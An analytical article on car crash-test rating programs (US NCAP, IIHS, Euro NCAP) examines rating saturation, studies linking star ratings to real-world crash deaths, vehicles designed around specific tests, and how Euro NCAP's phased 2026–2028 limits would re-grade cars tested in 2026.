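Part of the explanation is that cars now perform better in the tests. In *US Side NCAP Rating Trends Since 2011*, Toyota employees Buck, Hallman and Ham analyzed NHTSA's public side crash results, leaving out ratings carried over from earlier years. They found that the average relative risk fell between 2011 and 2015, while the test stayed the same. Toyota has an interest in that finding, but anyone can check it against the same data. It also fits NHTSA's estimate that a driver's average risk in the frontal test halved between model years 1995 and 2008. Both results are based on the dummies' readings, so they don't depend on where the program set the cutoffs between grades.

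Better test results don't prove that cars have improved equally in crashes that no one tests. In 2012, IIHS began crashing cars into a barrier that overlaps only a quarter of the car's width, on the driver's side. Manufacturers responded with stronger footwells and safety cages. Later research showed that they hadn't always strengthened the passenger's side, so IIHS added a test for that side in 2017 (IIHS, 2025). Drivers were better protected, but people could easily take a good grade to mean that the whole car had improved.

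The old American star ratings also left out some of what the dummies recorded. NHTSA based the frontal stars on readings from the head and chest, and the side stars on readings from the chest and lower spine. If another reading was alarming, or a door opened in a side crash, the agency could post a "Safety Concern" on its website, but the stars did not change. GAO found more than 140 such notices since model year 1990, 36 of them for vehicles with four or five stars.

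Many cars probably earn top scores partly because the tests stay the same for years, and the US evidence for this is strong. When NHTSA changed its tests for model year 2011, ratings fell at once. Cars can't have become that much more dangerous in a year, so many of the earlier stars must have depended on the easier standard. NHTSA attributed the largest drops to the new pole test, the wider range of dummy sizes and the additional readings. It then left the formula unchanged, and carmakers caught up.

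Regularly changing the test has not been enough to prevent saturation in Europe. Euro NCAP tightened its requirements between 2019 and 2025, but the share of five-star cars fell only from about 75 percent to 70. While the rules stayed the same from 2023 to 2025, ratings started out saturated and did not inflate further. The average was 4.8 stars in 2023, 4.6 in 2024 and 4.7 in 2025, though the 2023 figure comes from only 17 cars. Ratings probably stay high because manufacturers learn the requirements in advance and design new models to meet them. Euro NCAP's *Year in Numbers 2024* says that even companies new to the European market "swiftly adjusted to the new 5-star requirements".

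The choice of cars could also raise the scores, particularly in Europe, where carmakers often nominate their own models. Euro NCAP tested 108 cars in 2025, up from 41 the year before. It attributes the increase to new manufacturers, the growing number of electric and hybrid cars, and the announcement of tighter rules for 2026. Manufacturers with models that would do well under the old rules had good reason to have them tested before the change. If such cars had dominated the sample, however, the five-star share should have jumped, but it rose by only two percentage points. The three-star share fell from 12 percent to 2, so the rush may have changed the bottom of the distribution more than the top.

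Few weak cars can be going untested. In 2019, 92 percent of new cars sold in Europe had a valid Euro NCAP rating, and only 3 percent had never been rated. In the US, where the government picks the cars to test, ratings covered about 86 percent of the new fleet for model year 2024, according to NHTSA. If 98 percent of the rated vehicles had four or five stars and every unrated vehicle would have earned three or fewer, the share of the whole fleet with four or five stars would still be 84 percent. Selection can therefore explain some of the saturation, but not most of it.

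The lower grades of the rating scales are almost empty. Five equally common grades carry 2.32 bits of information per rating and three carry 1.58, so Euro NCAP lost 0.74 bits by leaving one and two stars unused. It lost another 0.6 bits in 2025 because ratings were unevenly split among the other three grades. The lowest American grades are for cars that are still legal but that carmakers have largely stopped building.

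A program could fill the empty grades by moving the cut-offs until each grade held a fifth of the cars. That would restore the full 2.32 bits, but it would also guarantee that some cars always got one star, however safe they were. As cars became more alike, chance variation between crash tests would decide more of the grades.

### Whether saturation is a failure

Consumer groups have criticized NHTSA's five-star ratings. Consumers Union (2016), then the advocacy arm of Consumer Reports, told the agency that the ratings had become "not particularly meaningful to consumers". FairWarning reported that Jason Levine, who ran the Center for Auto Safety, compared the program to handing out candy at Halloween. NHTSA has said that it makes no distinction above five stars, so it recognizes no "safest" car among those that earn them.

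The reply is that rating programs exist to make cars safer, so many top scores are a sign of success. In its 2015 proposal, NHTSA applauded manufacturers for meeting the challenge, even though it worried about telling exceptional cars apart. Aled Williams, Euro NCAP's program director, said of the November 2025 results that there were "more safe cars than ever before". IIHS went further and stopped rating children's booster seats in 2024 because most boosters on the market had earned the highest grade.

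American carmakers used a version of this argument against a tougher scale. The Alliance of Automobile Manufacturers, a trade group, told NHTSA that any addition to the program should significantly improve real-world safety, or it would only make cars more expensive. It wrote that the program should avoid "differentiation for differentiation's sake". That condition is reasonable, and it makes the dispute depend on how much highly rated cars still differ in real-world safety.

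Those differences mattered when GAO examined the American ratings. IIHS had given 27 vehicles its lowest grade for side crashes, mainly because they had no side airbags. NHTSA had given 21 of the same 27 four or five stars. NHTSA used a barrier about the size and weight of a compact car, while IIHS used a taller one shaped like an SUV. NHTSA's side rating also didn't account for the dummy's head. Because the 27 vehicles were the worst performers in one test, they don't show how common such cars were among all those with four or five stars. But a buyer would surely have wanted to know which cars lacked side airbags, and carmakers could add them. IIHS officials told GAO that their test had encouraged manufacturers to install side curtain airbags.

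## Whether more stars mean fewer deaths and injuries

Crash tests measure what happens to dummies in a few chosen crashes. To find out whether cars with more stars also protect people better on the road, researchers compare ratings with records of real crashes. In most of these studies, drivers of better-rated cars were less likely to die or be seriously injured. The evidence is fairly strong that cars with good ratings are safer than cars with poor ones, but weaker that cars with excellent ratings are safer than cars with good ones. The second comparison matters more to buyers today because so few new cars have poor ratings.

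### Separating the car from its driver

The simplest measure, deaths per registered car, depends heavily on who drives the car. *Correlation of NCAP Performance with Fatality Risk in Actual Head-On Collisions* (Kahane, 1994), a study Congress ordered from NHTSA, compares the Chevrolet Corvette with Volvo's 740 and 760 sedans. The Corvettes had 520 deaths a year per million cars and the Volvos had 60, but a Corvette isn't nine times as dangerous in the same crash. Adjusting for drivers' age and sex doesn't fully correct for this. The Chevrolet Nova and the four-door Toyota Corolla were essentially the same car, yet the Nova's death rate was 36 percent higher than the Corolla's even after adjustment.

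The car's mass is another confounder. When two cars collide, the heavier one changes speed less, which protects its driver but puts the other driver at greater risk. If heavier cars have more stars, a simple comparison attributes the effect of weight to the rating. The car's age is also a confounder, because newer cars tend to have better ratings but also have fewer deaths per mile for reasons unrelated to their design.

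Kahane dealt with this by studying only head-on collisions. Both drivers are in the same crash, so how carefully each was driving hardly affects which of them survives. The data covered 396 collisions in which both drivers wore seat belts, at least one died, and NHTSA had tested both models. Kahane calculated the expected number of driver deaths from the cars' weights and the drivers' ages and sexes, then compared it with the actual number. Weight, age and sex can easily affect survival more than a rating does. In fatal collisions between 20-year-old men in 3,000-pound cars and 50-year-old women in 2,500-pound cars, the formulas predict 10.8 times as many deaths among the women.

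In 125 of the collisions, one car's dummy had recorded a chest deceleration above 56 g in NHTSA's test and the other's had not:

| Chest reading in the test | Drivers who died | Expected deaths | Actual / expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 56 g | 80 | 68.2 | 1.17 |
| 56 g or less | 74 | 77.6 | 0.95 |

The risk of death was therefore 19 percent lower (1 − 0.95/1.17) in the cars with the better reading. With a score that combined the head, chest and thigh readings, the difference was 26 percent. That figure is probably slightly too high, because Kahane chose the weights in the score to fit these same collisions. Kahane's overall estimate was 15 to 25 percent.

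Leg injuries seldom kill anyone, yet drivers of cars with low thigh-load readings were 20 percent less likely to die. Kahane's partial explanation is that well-designed cars tend to do well on every reading, so a good thigh result is a sign of good engineering elsewhere. That sign is reliable only while manufacturers aren't specifically trying to improve the thigh reading.

GAO's *Highway Safety* compared the test results with driver death rates instead of comparing pairs of cars. It also found a statistically significant relationship, but the auditors doubted that repeated tests of the same model would give consistent results.

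### Euro NCAP stars and Swedish crashes

Swedish researchers have done much of the work on Euro NCAP's star ratings. In *How Do Euro NCAP Results Correlate with Real-Life Injury Risks?*, Lie and Tingvall (2002) used police reports of two-car crashes from 1994 to 2000. For each star rating, they divided the number of drivers killed or severely injured in cars with that rating by the number killed or severely injured in the cars they collided with. For three-star cars, the numbers were 127 and 208, a ratio of 0.61.

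The three-star cars were also heavier, averaging 1,450 kilograms compared with 1,260 for the two-star cars. Lie and Tingvall estimated that every 100 kilograms changes the risk by 7 percent. They corrected for this twice, because extra weight protects a car's own driver and endangers the driver of the other car.

| Rating | Crashes with a severe or fatal injury | Ratio before correction | Ratio after correction |
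|---|---|---|---|
| Two stars | 226 | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| Three stars | 267 | 0.61 | 0.75 |
| Four stars | 59 | 0.65 | 0.70 |

Before the correction, four-star cars looked slightly worse than three-star ones. Afterward, the risk fell with each star, by about 12 percent per star when a straight line was fitted to the results. There was no difference for minor injuries. Four-star cars, the top group, were involved in only 59 of the crashes, so how they compare with the other groups is quite uncertain.

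Accounting for mass made an even clearer difference in German data. *Method Development Study on Generating a Safety Performance Indicator*, by Bäumer, Hautzinger and Pfeiffer, reviews this research for Germany's federal road research institute. In one analysis it cites, the estimated share of drivers who died or were seriously injured was 28 percent lower in four-star cars than in two-star cars. Once the analysts accounted for mass, the difference shrank to 17 percent, and two- and three-star cars did not differ significantly.

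*Developments in car crash safety*, a much larger Swedish study that Kullgren, Axelsson and colleagues presented in 2019, compared five-star with two-star cars. The risk of a serious or fatal injury was 22 percent lower in the five-star cars (±4 points), and the risk of death was 40 percent lower (±16 points). According to Bäumer and colleagues, a 2010 study by Kullgren and others had put these differences at 23 and 68 percent. The estimate for deaths probably changed more because deaths are rare, so a few more or fewer can change the result.

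Weaknesses in these methods could bias the result in either direction. Unlike Kahane's, the Swedish ratios don't correct for the drivers' age and sex. If older people tend to buy better-rated cars, the stars will look less useful than they are. Bäumer and colleagues point out that the 2019 analysis doesn't fully use the pairing of cars in each crash, so it may underestimate the effect.

The evidence for pedestrians is more mixed. Bäumer and colleagues cite an EU project that used British, French and German data and found no significant difference between cars with one and two stars for pedestrian protection. A later German study of 7,576 accidents used the underlying points instead of the stars. It estimated that a pedestrian was 35 percent less likely to die when hit by a car with 22 points than by one with 5. It also covered newer cars, so the finer scale may not be the only reason it found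 a relationship.

### Does the fifth star matter?

If each extra star makes less difference to real injuries than the one before, saturation at the top of the scale matters little to buyers. The 2019 Swedish study is the best available test of this because it gives a risk for each adult-protection rating from two to five stars. The figures below come from Bäumer and colleagues, who say they are based on 102,466 crashes. A value of 1 means that drivers of the rated cars fared the same as the drivers they collided with.

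| Driver's injury | 2 stars | 3 stars | 4 stars | 5 stars | Change from 2 to 4 | Change from 4 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 1.03 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.85 | −13% | −6% |
| Serious or fatal | 0.96 | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.75 | −17% | −6% |
| Fatal | 0.84 | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.50 | −17% | −29% |

Going from two to four stars reduces the risk of serious or fatal injury by 17 percent, or about 9 percent per star. Going from four to five reduces it by 6 percent, so the fifth star helps only a little less than each of the two before it. For deaths alone, the fifth star seems to help more than the previous two together, but that is hard to believe because the death estimates have wide margins of error and four-star cars did no better than three-star cars.

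The difference between four-star and five-star cars from the same year may also be smaller than the table suggests. No car had five stars before 2001, so the five-star group must be newer on average than the four-star group, and newer designs are generally much safer. The same study found that the risk of serious or fatal injury was 58 percent lower in models launched from 2015 to 2018 than in those launched in the early 1980s. The analysis adjusted for the year of the crash, but cars that crash in the same year can differ in age.

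Kahane's American data show a similar pattern. Cars with poor test results had clearly higher death rates, but death rates did not differ significantly between average and exceptionally good cars. The data covered fewer than 400 collisions, however, so Kahane could easily have missed a difference of 6 percent.

All of these European studies of car occupants used the stars or points for adult protection, so none validates Euro NCAP's overall rating. Under that rating, the Cupra Raval has four stars and the Kia Seltos has five, although the Raval scored higher for Crash Protection. The Swedish results therefore support comparing cars by Euro NCAP's crash scores more than by its overall stars.

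### What the IIHS grades predict

IIHS has compared its grades with death rates several times. Its moderate overlap test, introduced in 1995, crashes 40 percent of the car's front into a deformable barrier at 40 miles per hour. In Farmer's *Relationships of frontal offset crash test results to real-world driver fatality rates* (2005), vehicles rated good generally had lower death rates than those rated poor. The two middle grades were less informative because their death rates sometimes fell outside the range between good and poor.

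Farmer also looked at head-on crashes between vehicles of the same type, one rated good and the other poor. The driver of the good vehicle had 74 percent lower odds of dying, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 28 to 91 percent (Schumacher, Teoh and Nolan, 2026, *Lives saved through the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's crashworthiness ratings program*). IIHS usually advertises 46 percent for such crashes. Both figures can be right, because a reduction in odds is not the same as a reduction in risk. If 70 percent of the drivers in poor vehicles died and 38 percent of those in good ones, the risk would be 46 percent lower, but the odds would fall from 70:30 to 38:62, which is 74 percent lower. When Farmer included all types of crashes, the odds were only 34 percent lower and the confidence interval included zero.

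Other tests show similar patterns. Drivers of vehicles rated good in the original side test are 70 percent less likely to die in a driver-side crash than drivers of poor-rated vehicles, according to IIHS. For the driver-side small overlap test, where only a quarter of the vehicle's front hits the barrier, drivers of good-rated vehicles are 12 percent less likely to die in a frontal crash of any kind, according to *Small overlap front crash rating program delivers real-world benefits* (IIHS, 2023). The 12 percent figure covers many crashes that look nothing like the test, so it doesn't mean the small overlap test is a worse guide to the crashes it simulates.

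### Cars built for the test

Lie and Tingvall warned in 2002 that a car designed entirely for good Euro NCAP results would not necessarily do well on the road. They recommended watching real crash data for such cars.

IIHS's small overlap test at first covered only the driver's side. *Small overlap gap* (IIHS, 2016) reports the results of passenger-side crashes of seven small SUVs with good ratings. *New crash test spotlights lagging protection for rear passengers* (IIHS, 2022) reports the results of repeating the moderate overlap test on 15 small SUVs with a second dummy, the size of a small woman, behind the driver. The speed, barrier and overlap stayed the same.

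| Vehicles and test | Good | Acceptable | Marginal | Poor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 small SUVs, driver's side | 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Same 7, passenger's side | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 15 small SUVs, original test | 15 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Same 15, with a rear passenger | 2 | 1 | 3 | 9 |

The grades in the old tests were identical, so they carried no information. The seven SUVs' passenger-side grades, by contrast, carried 1.84 bits, close to the maximum of 2 bits for four possible grades.

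The Toyota RAV4 did worst in the passenger-side test. The barrier pushed up to 13 inches further into the cabin than it had on the driver's side, and the door opened. The difference for the Nissan Rogue was 10 inches, and the pillar that holds the door hinges tore off. These two SUVs had visibly different structures on the left and right. The Subaru Forester and Mazda CX-5 looked symmetrical, but the barrier also went much further into them on the passenger's side, probably because their makers had used stronger or thicker material only on the driver's side.

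Cars are never perfectly symmetrical, and the mounts for the steering wheel and pedals may brace the driver's side a little. But when IIHS ran the moderate overlap test on the passenger side of the RAV4 and the Honda CR-V, both did about as well as on the driver's side. Many models are tested this way on both sides, because they are sold worldwide and countries that drive on the left run the test on the right-hand side of the car. The RAV4's passenger side was much weaker than its driver's side in the small overlap crash, which only IIHS had tested, and only on the driver's side. This is strong evidence that the choice of test shaped the car.

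Strengthening the driver's side first saves more lives per dollar, because every car has a driver and many trips have no passenger, so it isn't evidence of cheating. David Zuby, then the chief research officer of IIHS, said the institute had even encouraged manufacturers to do this if it let them improve more models quickly. But buyers couldn't tell from a good rating that it covered only one of the two front seats. More than 1,600 front passengers died in frontal crashes in the US in 2014.

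IIHS closed the gap by rating the passenger's side too, which gave manufacturers another target. Most vehicles did well. In the first official round, in October 2017, 10 of 13 midsize cars earned good ratings, according to Cars.com's *10 Cars Pass IIHS' New Passenger-Side Crash Test*. The following April, five of seven small SUVs did, the repair-trade magazine FenderBender (2018) reported. Midsize SUVs had more trouble in June, when two of eight rated below acceptable. IIHS (2017) noted that many of the midsize cars had improved passenger airbags, which appeared to be designed for its test and one the government was considering.

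Protection in the back seat fell behind in a different way. Passengers there used to be safer than those in front, because the greatest danger in a frontal crash was that the front of the cabin would collapse. Manufacturers then made cabins so strong that they barely deform in the moderate overlap test, and they gave the front seats airbags and belts that tighten in a crash and then yield slightly to protect the chest. Fewer than half of new vehicles had such belts in the back in 2022. In vehicles from model year 2007 onward, belted people in the back have a 46 percent higher risk of fatal injury than those in front. This is because front seats have improved more, not because back seats have become more dangerous.

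A good score in the original test accurately reflected how well a car protected its driver. Even in the nine SUVs rated poor in the newer test, the driver's dummy showed a low risk of serious injury. But the original test didn't measure the risk to people in the back seat. Some of the remedies may have been cheap. The Ford Escape was one of the two vehicles rated good, but only if built after May 2022, when Ford adjusted the rear seat belts. The grades also depended on the scoring method. In 2024 IIHS changed how it accounts for the position of the rear shoulder belt, and the RAV4 dropped from acceptable to marginal.

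Euro NCAP has the same problem. One of its officials told Auto Express, a British car magazine, that "there is a formula to get five stars" and that everyone knows it. From 2026, its testers may vary the scenarios they use to test driver assistance systems.

### Whether narrow tests still save lives

The best defense of narrow, predictable tests is that cars became safer while manufacturers were designing for the tests. In Kahane's data, the share of cars with a poor combined score fell from 49 percent in model years 1979–82 to 9 percent in model years 1987–91. Over the same period, a belted driver's risk of dying in a head-on collision fell by 24 percent, after adjustment for weight, age and sex. Most of both declines came by the mid-1980s. Kahane didn't credit the program with all of the improvement, since the government had also begun to require airbags or automatic seat belts.

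Schumacher and colleagues, who work for IIHS, have estimated the effect of five of its tests. For each year and test, they ask how many more people would have died if the share of vehicles rated good had stayed where it started:

lives saved = D × E × (G − G₀) / (1 − E × G)

Here D is the number of deaths in the relevant type of crash, E is the reduction in the death rate associated with a good rating, G is the share of rated vehicles on the road that are good, and G₀ is that share at the start. Suppose 1,000 people die in a year, a good rating reduces the death rate by 20 percent, and the share of good vehicles has risen from 20 to 80 percent. The formula gives 1,000 × 0.2 × 0.6 / 0.84, or about 143 lives saved that year.

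| IIHS test | Introduced | Estimated lives saved, 1999–2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate overlap | 1995 | 24,920 |
| Side | 2003 | 18,224 |
| Roof strength | 2009 | 1,432 |
| Small overlap, driver's side | 2012 | 3,592 |
| Small overlap, passenger's side | 2017 | 185 |

The total is about 48,000. In this calculation, saturation saves lives, because the total rises as good vehicles replace the others on the road. The newer tests have smaller totals partly because they have had less time to have an effect. The passenger-side estimate is also diluted because it includes driver deaths, which a stronger passenger side does little to prevent.

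The total probably overstates what the tests caused, because it attributes the whole increase in good ratings to IIHS, although laws, competition and other rating programs also contributed. Schumacher and colleagues tried to limit this problem by comparing only vehicles with side airbags and electronic stability control once the government had decided to require them. They also separated belted from unbelted occupants, which lowered the estimate from 52,937 to 48,352. But they used deaths per registered vehicle, the measure on which Corvettes do so badly, and mostly didn't adjust for drivers or weight. In 2024, NHTSA's analysts did their own count of lives saved by vehicle technology. They credited none to any testing program after the first few years of US NCAP, because they had already counted the same improvements under specific technologies.

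Even if the tests caused only a quarter of the improvement, they would have saved some 12,000 lives, far more than cars that only looked safe in a laboratory could have saved. But the gains depended on IIHS looking for what its tests had missed. It developed the small overlap test after investigating how people were still dying in vehicles with good moderate overlap ratings, and the rear-passenger test after finding that people in the back were often hurt worse than those in front.

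## How Euro NCAP raises its standard every three years

Since 2020, Euro NCAP has changed its tests and its requirements for each star every three years, most recently in 2026. Nine of the ten cars in its November 2026 results still earned five stars, but judging by their published scores, all nine qualified only because some thresholds are temporarily low. Those thresholds will rise in 2027 and 2028.

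### Revisions since 2009

Before 2009, Euro NCAP gave each car separate ratings for protecting adults, children and pedestrians. A carmaker could advertise five stars for adult protection on a car that protected pedestrians poorly. In 2009 Euro NCAP combined these ratings and a new score for safety technology into one overall star rating, with a minimum for each area. It then raised the pedestrian minimum in steps until 2012, so phasing in a tougher limit had a precedent before 2026.

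| Year | Main changes |
|---|---|
| 2009 | One overall rating; points for electronic stability control and other safety technology |
| 2014 | Automatic emergency braking for other cars |
| 2015 | A frontal crash across the car's full width; a heavier barrier in the side crash |
| 2016 | Automatic braking for pedestrians; an optional second rating for cars with a safety pack |
| 2018 | Automatic braking for cyclists |
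| 2020 | A frontal crash against a moving barrier; protection of occupants on the far side in a side crash |
| 2023 | Tests with motorcycles and crossing traffic; detection of a child left in the car; escape from a car under water |
| 2026 | The four stages; driver assistance tests on public roads; a wider range of body sizes in crash tests |

In the 2010s Euro NCAP changed its requirements in small batches, often only a year or two apart, so a five-star rating in 2016 had different requirements from one in 2014. Since 2020 it has combined its changes into one large revision every three years. Euro NCAP (2025) called the 2026 rules the largest revision since the overall rating began. It also said it would keep to the three-year interval, so the next revision should come in 2029.

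With a fixed cycle, carmakers know well ahead when the rules will change, and buyers can compare the scores of cars from the same cycle because those cars took the same tests. But the cycle hasn't kept five-star ratings scarce, even in 2023, just after a revision.

Part of the 2026 revision responds to complaints from drivers, many of whom find lane-keeping systems and speed warnings intrusive. Euro NCAP now tests these systems on public roads as well as on the test track, and it awards points for smooth steering interventions. Cars also earn points for having physical buttons for common functions and technology that detects when a driver has pressed the accelerator instead of the brake.

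### Who writes the protocols, and how early carmakers see them

Euro NCAP's staff draft the protocols with working groups of specialists from its member organizations and test laboratories. Carmakers and their suppliers comment through their trade associations but have no vote on the final text because they aren't members.

Euro NCAP also meets manufacturers directly. It says that in 2025 it held such events outside Europe for the first time: a "Manufacturers' Viewing" in Tianjin and an industry liaison meeting in Chongqing. Both were for Chinese companies that export to Europe, and more meetings followed in spring 2026.

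Good tests would be hard to write without the industry. Carmakers and suppliers know what a sensor can detect and what it costs to fit one to every car. They are also often the first to notice that a test gives different results in different laboratories. But they gain from limits that their next models will meet anyway. NHTSA has to answer comments in public when it changes its program, while Euro NCAP, a private association, has no such duty. Outsiders therefore can't easily tell how much the industry influenced a particular limit.

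Carmakers learn about a revision gradually. Euro NCAP outlined the 2026 changes in its *Vision 2030* roadmap in November 2022, about three years before they took effect. It released the protocols, with the exact tests and limits, during 2025, so carmakers had the full rules for less than a year before those rules took effect. Details can change even later. The current version of the overall protocol dates from July 2026, the same month as the first results.

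A new car usually takes three to five years to develop. Manufacturers settle the body structure early because they have to order the tools that press its panels. They can adjust software until the car goes on sale, and sometimes afterward. Three years' notice is enough to influence a design that is just beginning, but too late to change the structure of many cars that will face the new tests. With a year's notice, a manufacturer can still recalibrate the automatic braking or make an optional sensor standard.

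### The soft landing

Euro NCAP gives carmakers extra time through its "soft landing", the lower limits for the first two years of the new scheme. The minimum scores for five stars are:

| Stage | 2026 | 2027 | From 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Driving | 60 | 70 | 80 |
| Crash Avoidance | 70 | 80 | 80 |
| Crash Protection | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Post-Crash Safety | 80 | 80 | 80 |

The limits for each lower star level are 10 points below those for the level above, and they rise on the same dates. A four-star design can therefore drop to three stars even if neither the car nor the tests change.

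The protocol gives "sufficient lead time" as the reason for the soft landing. Carmakers' experience probably matters too, since Euro NCAP is not lenient on the crash tests even though a car's structure takes longest to change. Carmakers have decades of practice with crash tests, while much of what is new in 2026 concerns driver monitoring and driver assistance. The November results fit this explanation. The nine five-star cars averaged 89 points for Crash Protection and 92 for Post-Crash Safety, but only 79 for Crash Avoidance and 67 for Safe Driving.

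The electric BMW iX3 earned five stars in July 2026, with 73 points for Safe Driving. When Autotouring (2026), the magazine of Luxembourg's automobile club, asked how the car would do under the 2028 limits, Euro NCAP replied that the iX3 would miss five stars unless BMW made its optional steering assistance standard.

The published rules lead to the same conclusion. Steering assistance is worth up to 5 points, which could raise the iX3's Safe Driving score to 78. The car scored 83 for Crash Avoidance, 3 points more than it would need in 2028, and the compensation rule would let it use 2 of those points to bring Safe Driving up to 80. Without steering assistance, Safe Driving could reach only 76, even with all 3 spare points.

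The rising limits don't require BMW to fix the iX3's most obvious weakness, its protection of a pedestrian's pelvis, which scored 17 percent. The car scored 64 percent for protecting pedestrians and cyclists overall. Strong results in the other crash tests still lifted its Crash Protection score to 86, and the limit for that stage stays at 80. BMW could therefore keep the same front end through 2028 without losing a star.

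If Euro NCAP revises its tests in 2029, the full set of 80-point limits will apply for only one year. Carmakers will spend most of the cycle working toward a standard that is about to change again. That suits a program meant to keep cars improving, but the star limits will be different in each year from 2026 to 2028. Buyers can still compare the stage scores across those years if the tests stay the same.

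### The first results under the new rules

Results under the new rules were slow to appear. Euro NCAP's *Press & media* page lists no release of new-car results between 10 December 2025 and 8 July 2026. The July release, *A new benchmark for vehicle safety* (2026), covered two large electric cars, the BMW iX3 and the ZEEKR 7GT. Results for four smaller electric cars followed in September.

| Car | Safe Driving | Crash Avoidance | Crash Protection | Post-Crash Safety | Stars |
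|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BMW iX3 | 73 | 83 | 86 | 95 | 5 |
| ZEEKR 7GT | 79 | 89 | 93 | 95 | 5 |
| AION UT | 66 | 74 | 91 | 88 | 5 |
| Geely E2 | 79 | 72 | 86 | 95 | 5 |
| Leapmotor B05 | 66 | 77 | 92 | 89 | 5 |
| Cupra Raval, standard | 58 | 66 | 91 | 95 | 4 |

In November, nine of ten cars earned five stars and the Nissan Leaf earned four. Across the three releases, 14 of 16 cars (88 percent) have five stars, compared with 70 percent in 2025 under the old rules. Judging by the stars alone, Euro NCAP's largest revision in 17 years has made the top grade more common.

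The difference could be chance. If every car had a 70 percent probability of earning five stars, at least 14 out of 16 would do so about one time in ten. The results also aren't independent, since three of the November cars come from one brand, Lepas, and two of those have identical scores. Manufacturers that were ready for the new rules may also have put their cars forward first.

Euro NCAP denies that the top grade has become easier to get. It told Autotouring that a five-star car in 2026 "will most certainly also be a 5-star vehicle" under the 2025 scheme. It gave no figures to support this judgment, but the scale of the new requirements makes it believable. The new rules can be harder than the old ones and still be too easy to show which new cars are safer.

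Individual results separate these cars much better than their overall ratings, which are five stars for all of them. On public roads, the BMW X5 correctly identified the speed limit in 91 percent of cases, the iX3 in 86 percent, the Mercedes-Benz GLE and the ZEEKR in 79 percent, and the AION UT in 68 percent.

### The November cars under the 2027 and 2028 limits

Euro NCAP has already announced its future limits. The next table applies them to the ten November cars, using the scores in Hesse's results table. The 2026 stars are official. The 2027 and 2028 stars are calculated with the compensation rule, on the assumption that neither the cars nor the tests change.

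| Car | Safe Driving | Crash Avoidance | Crash Protection | Post-Crash Safety | 2026 stars | 2027 limits | 2028 limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercedes-Benz GLE | 74 | 87 | 90 | 92 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| BMW X5 | 71 | 85 | 87 | 92 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| Škoda Peaq | 65 | 78 | 94 | 92 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| GWM ORA 5 | 70 | 71 | 91 | 92 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| GWM H7 | 69 | 76 | 88 | 90 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Lepas L4 | 64 | 84 | 90 | 92 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
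| Lepas L6 | 62 | 78 | 87 | 95 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Lepas L8 PHEV | 62 | 78 | 87 | 95 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Kia Seltos | 67 | 71 | 84 | 90 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Nissan Leaf | 59 | 58 | 78 | 85 | 4 | 3 | 2 |

The nine five-star cars become two under the 2027 limits and none under those for 2028.

The GLE comes closest to keeping its fifth star. In 2028 it would need 80 points for Safe Driving, and it has 74. It has 7 points to spare in Crash Avoidance, but the compensation rule lets it transfer only 5 of them, so it reaches 79. The X5 also gets 5 points this way and reaches 76.

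Under the 2027 limits, the GWM H7 would miss five stars by one point. It is 4 points short in Crash Avoidance and 1 short in Safe Driving. It has 8 surplus points in Crash Protection and could use 4 of them to cover the Crash Avoidance shortfall, but the rest can't be transferred to Safe Driving. The same restriction kept the standard Cupra Raval from earning a fifth star.

The Škoda Peaq has the best Crash Protection score of any car tested in 2026 so far, yet it would get only four stars in both later years. In 2028 it would get the fourth star only through compensation, by moving 5 points from Crash Avoidance to Safe Driving. The Lepas L4 would also need compensation, but it would end up at 69 points, one short of the four-star minimum.

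Entropy, the measure of how much a grade tells a buyer on average, shows what happens to the scale:

| Limits | 5 stars | 4 stars | 3 stars | 2 stars | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 9 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.47 |
| 2027 | 2 | 7 | 1 | 0 | 1.16 |
| 2028 | 0 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 1.36 |

For the same ten cars and test results, the stars would carry almost three times as much information under the 2028 limits as under the current 2026 limits. The stage scores already show the differences between the cars, but the 2026 limits are too low for most of these differences to affect the stars.

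None of this is a forecast, because Euro NCAP won't take stars away from these cars in 2028 and carmakers will improve the models it tests by then. Some improvements look easy. Cupra's optional safety pack raises the Raval from 58 to 72 points for Safe Driving and from 66 to 77 for Crash Avoidance. With 3 points borrowed from Crash Protection, these scores are enough for five stars under the 2027 limits, but not the 2028 limits. Cupra could get the same scores on the basic rating by making the pack standard, although the car would cost more.

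Mercedes needs an even smaller improvement. The GLE gets no points for detecting a child left in the car because the detector isn't standard (García, 2026, *El GLE se adelanta a las reglas de seguridad de 2027*). The protocol offers up to 10 points for detecting occupants, and the X5 earned 60 percent for its child detector. A similar system could raise the GLE's Safe Driving score from 74 to about 80 points, enough for five stars in 2028 without borrowing points.

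Carmakers can probably get many of their cars to the top grade again by 2028, as they did in earlier cycles. To do so, they would have to fit every car with safety equipment that many of them now sell as an extra or leave out.

### Why reports name only the GLE

Several reports on the November results single out the GLE as ready for 2027. Hesse attributes this assessment to Euro NCAP. *10 SUV im Crashtest* (Strubreiter, 2026) credits only the GLE with meeting the 2027 criteria. García and *Le Mercedes GLE obtient cinq étoiles Euro NCAP et remplit déjà 2027* (Bouchaala, 2026) call it the first car tested in 2026 to meet them.

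The published scores don't support the stronger claim. The limits for 2027 are 70 for Safe Driving and 80 for Crash Avoidance, and the X5 scored 71 and 85. The iX3 and the ZEEKR 7GT also clear every limit, and their results came out in July, four months before the GLE's. The ZEEKR is the only one of the 16 cars that would keep its five stars in 2028 if one point moved from Crash Avoidance to Safe Driving.

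The X5 could in principle fail some other requirement. It can't be failing the rule against a zero score for any critical body region, because it would then have only four stars today. A change to the tests in 2027 might lower its score, but the X5 could lose as many as 6 points for Safe Driving and make up the shortfall from Crash Avoidance. *El SUV que menos se equivoca con los límites de velocidad* (Ruiz de Lara, 2026) goes through the X5's results in detail and mentions nothing that would rule it out.

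Most likely, Euro NCAP praised the GLE because it had the best Safe Driving and Crash Avoidance scores of the round, and some journalists took this to mean no other car qualified. Aled Williams, the program director, named both the GLE and the X5 as the cars raising the standard in those two stages.

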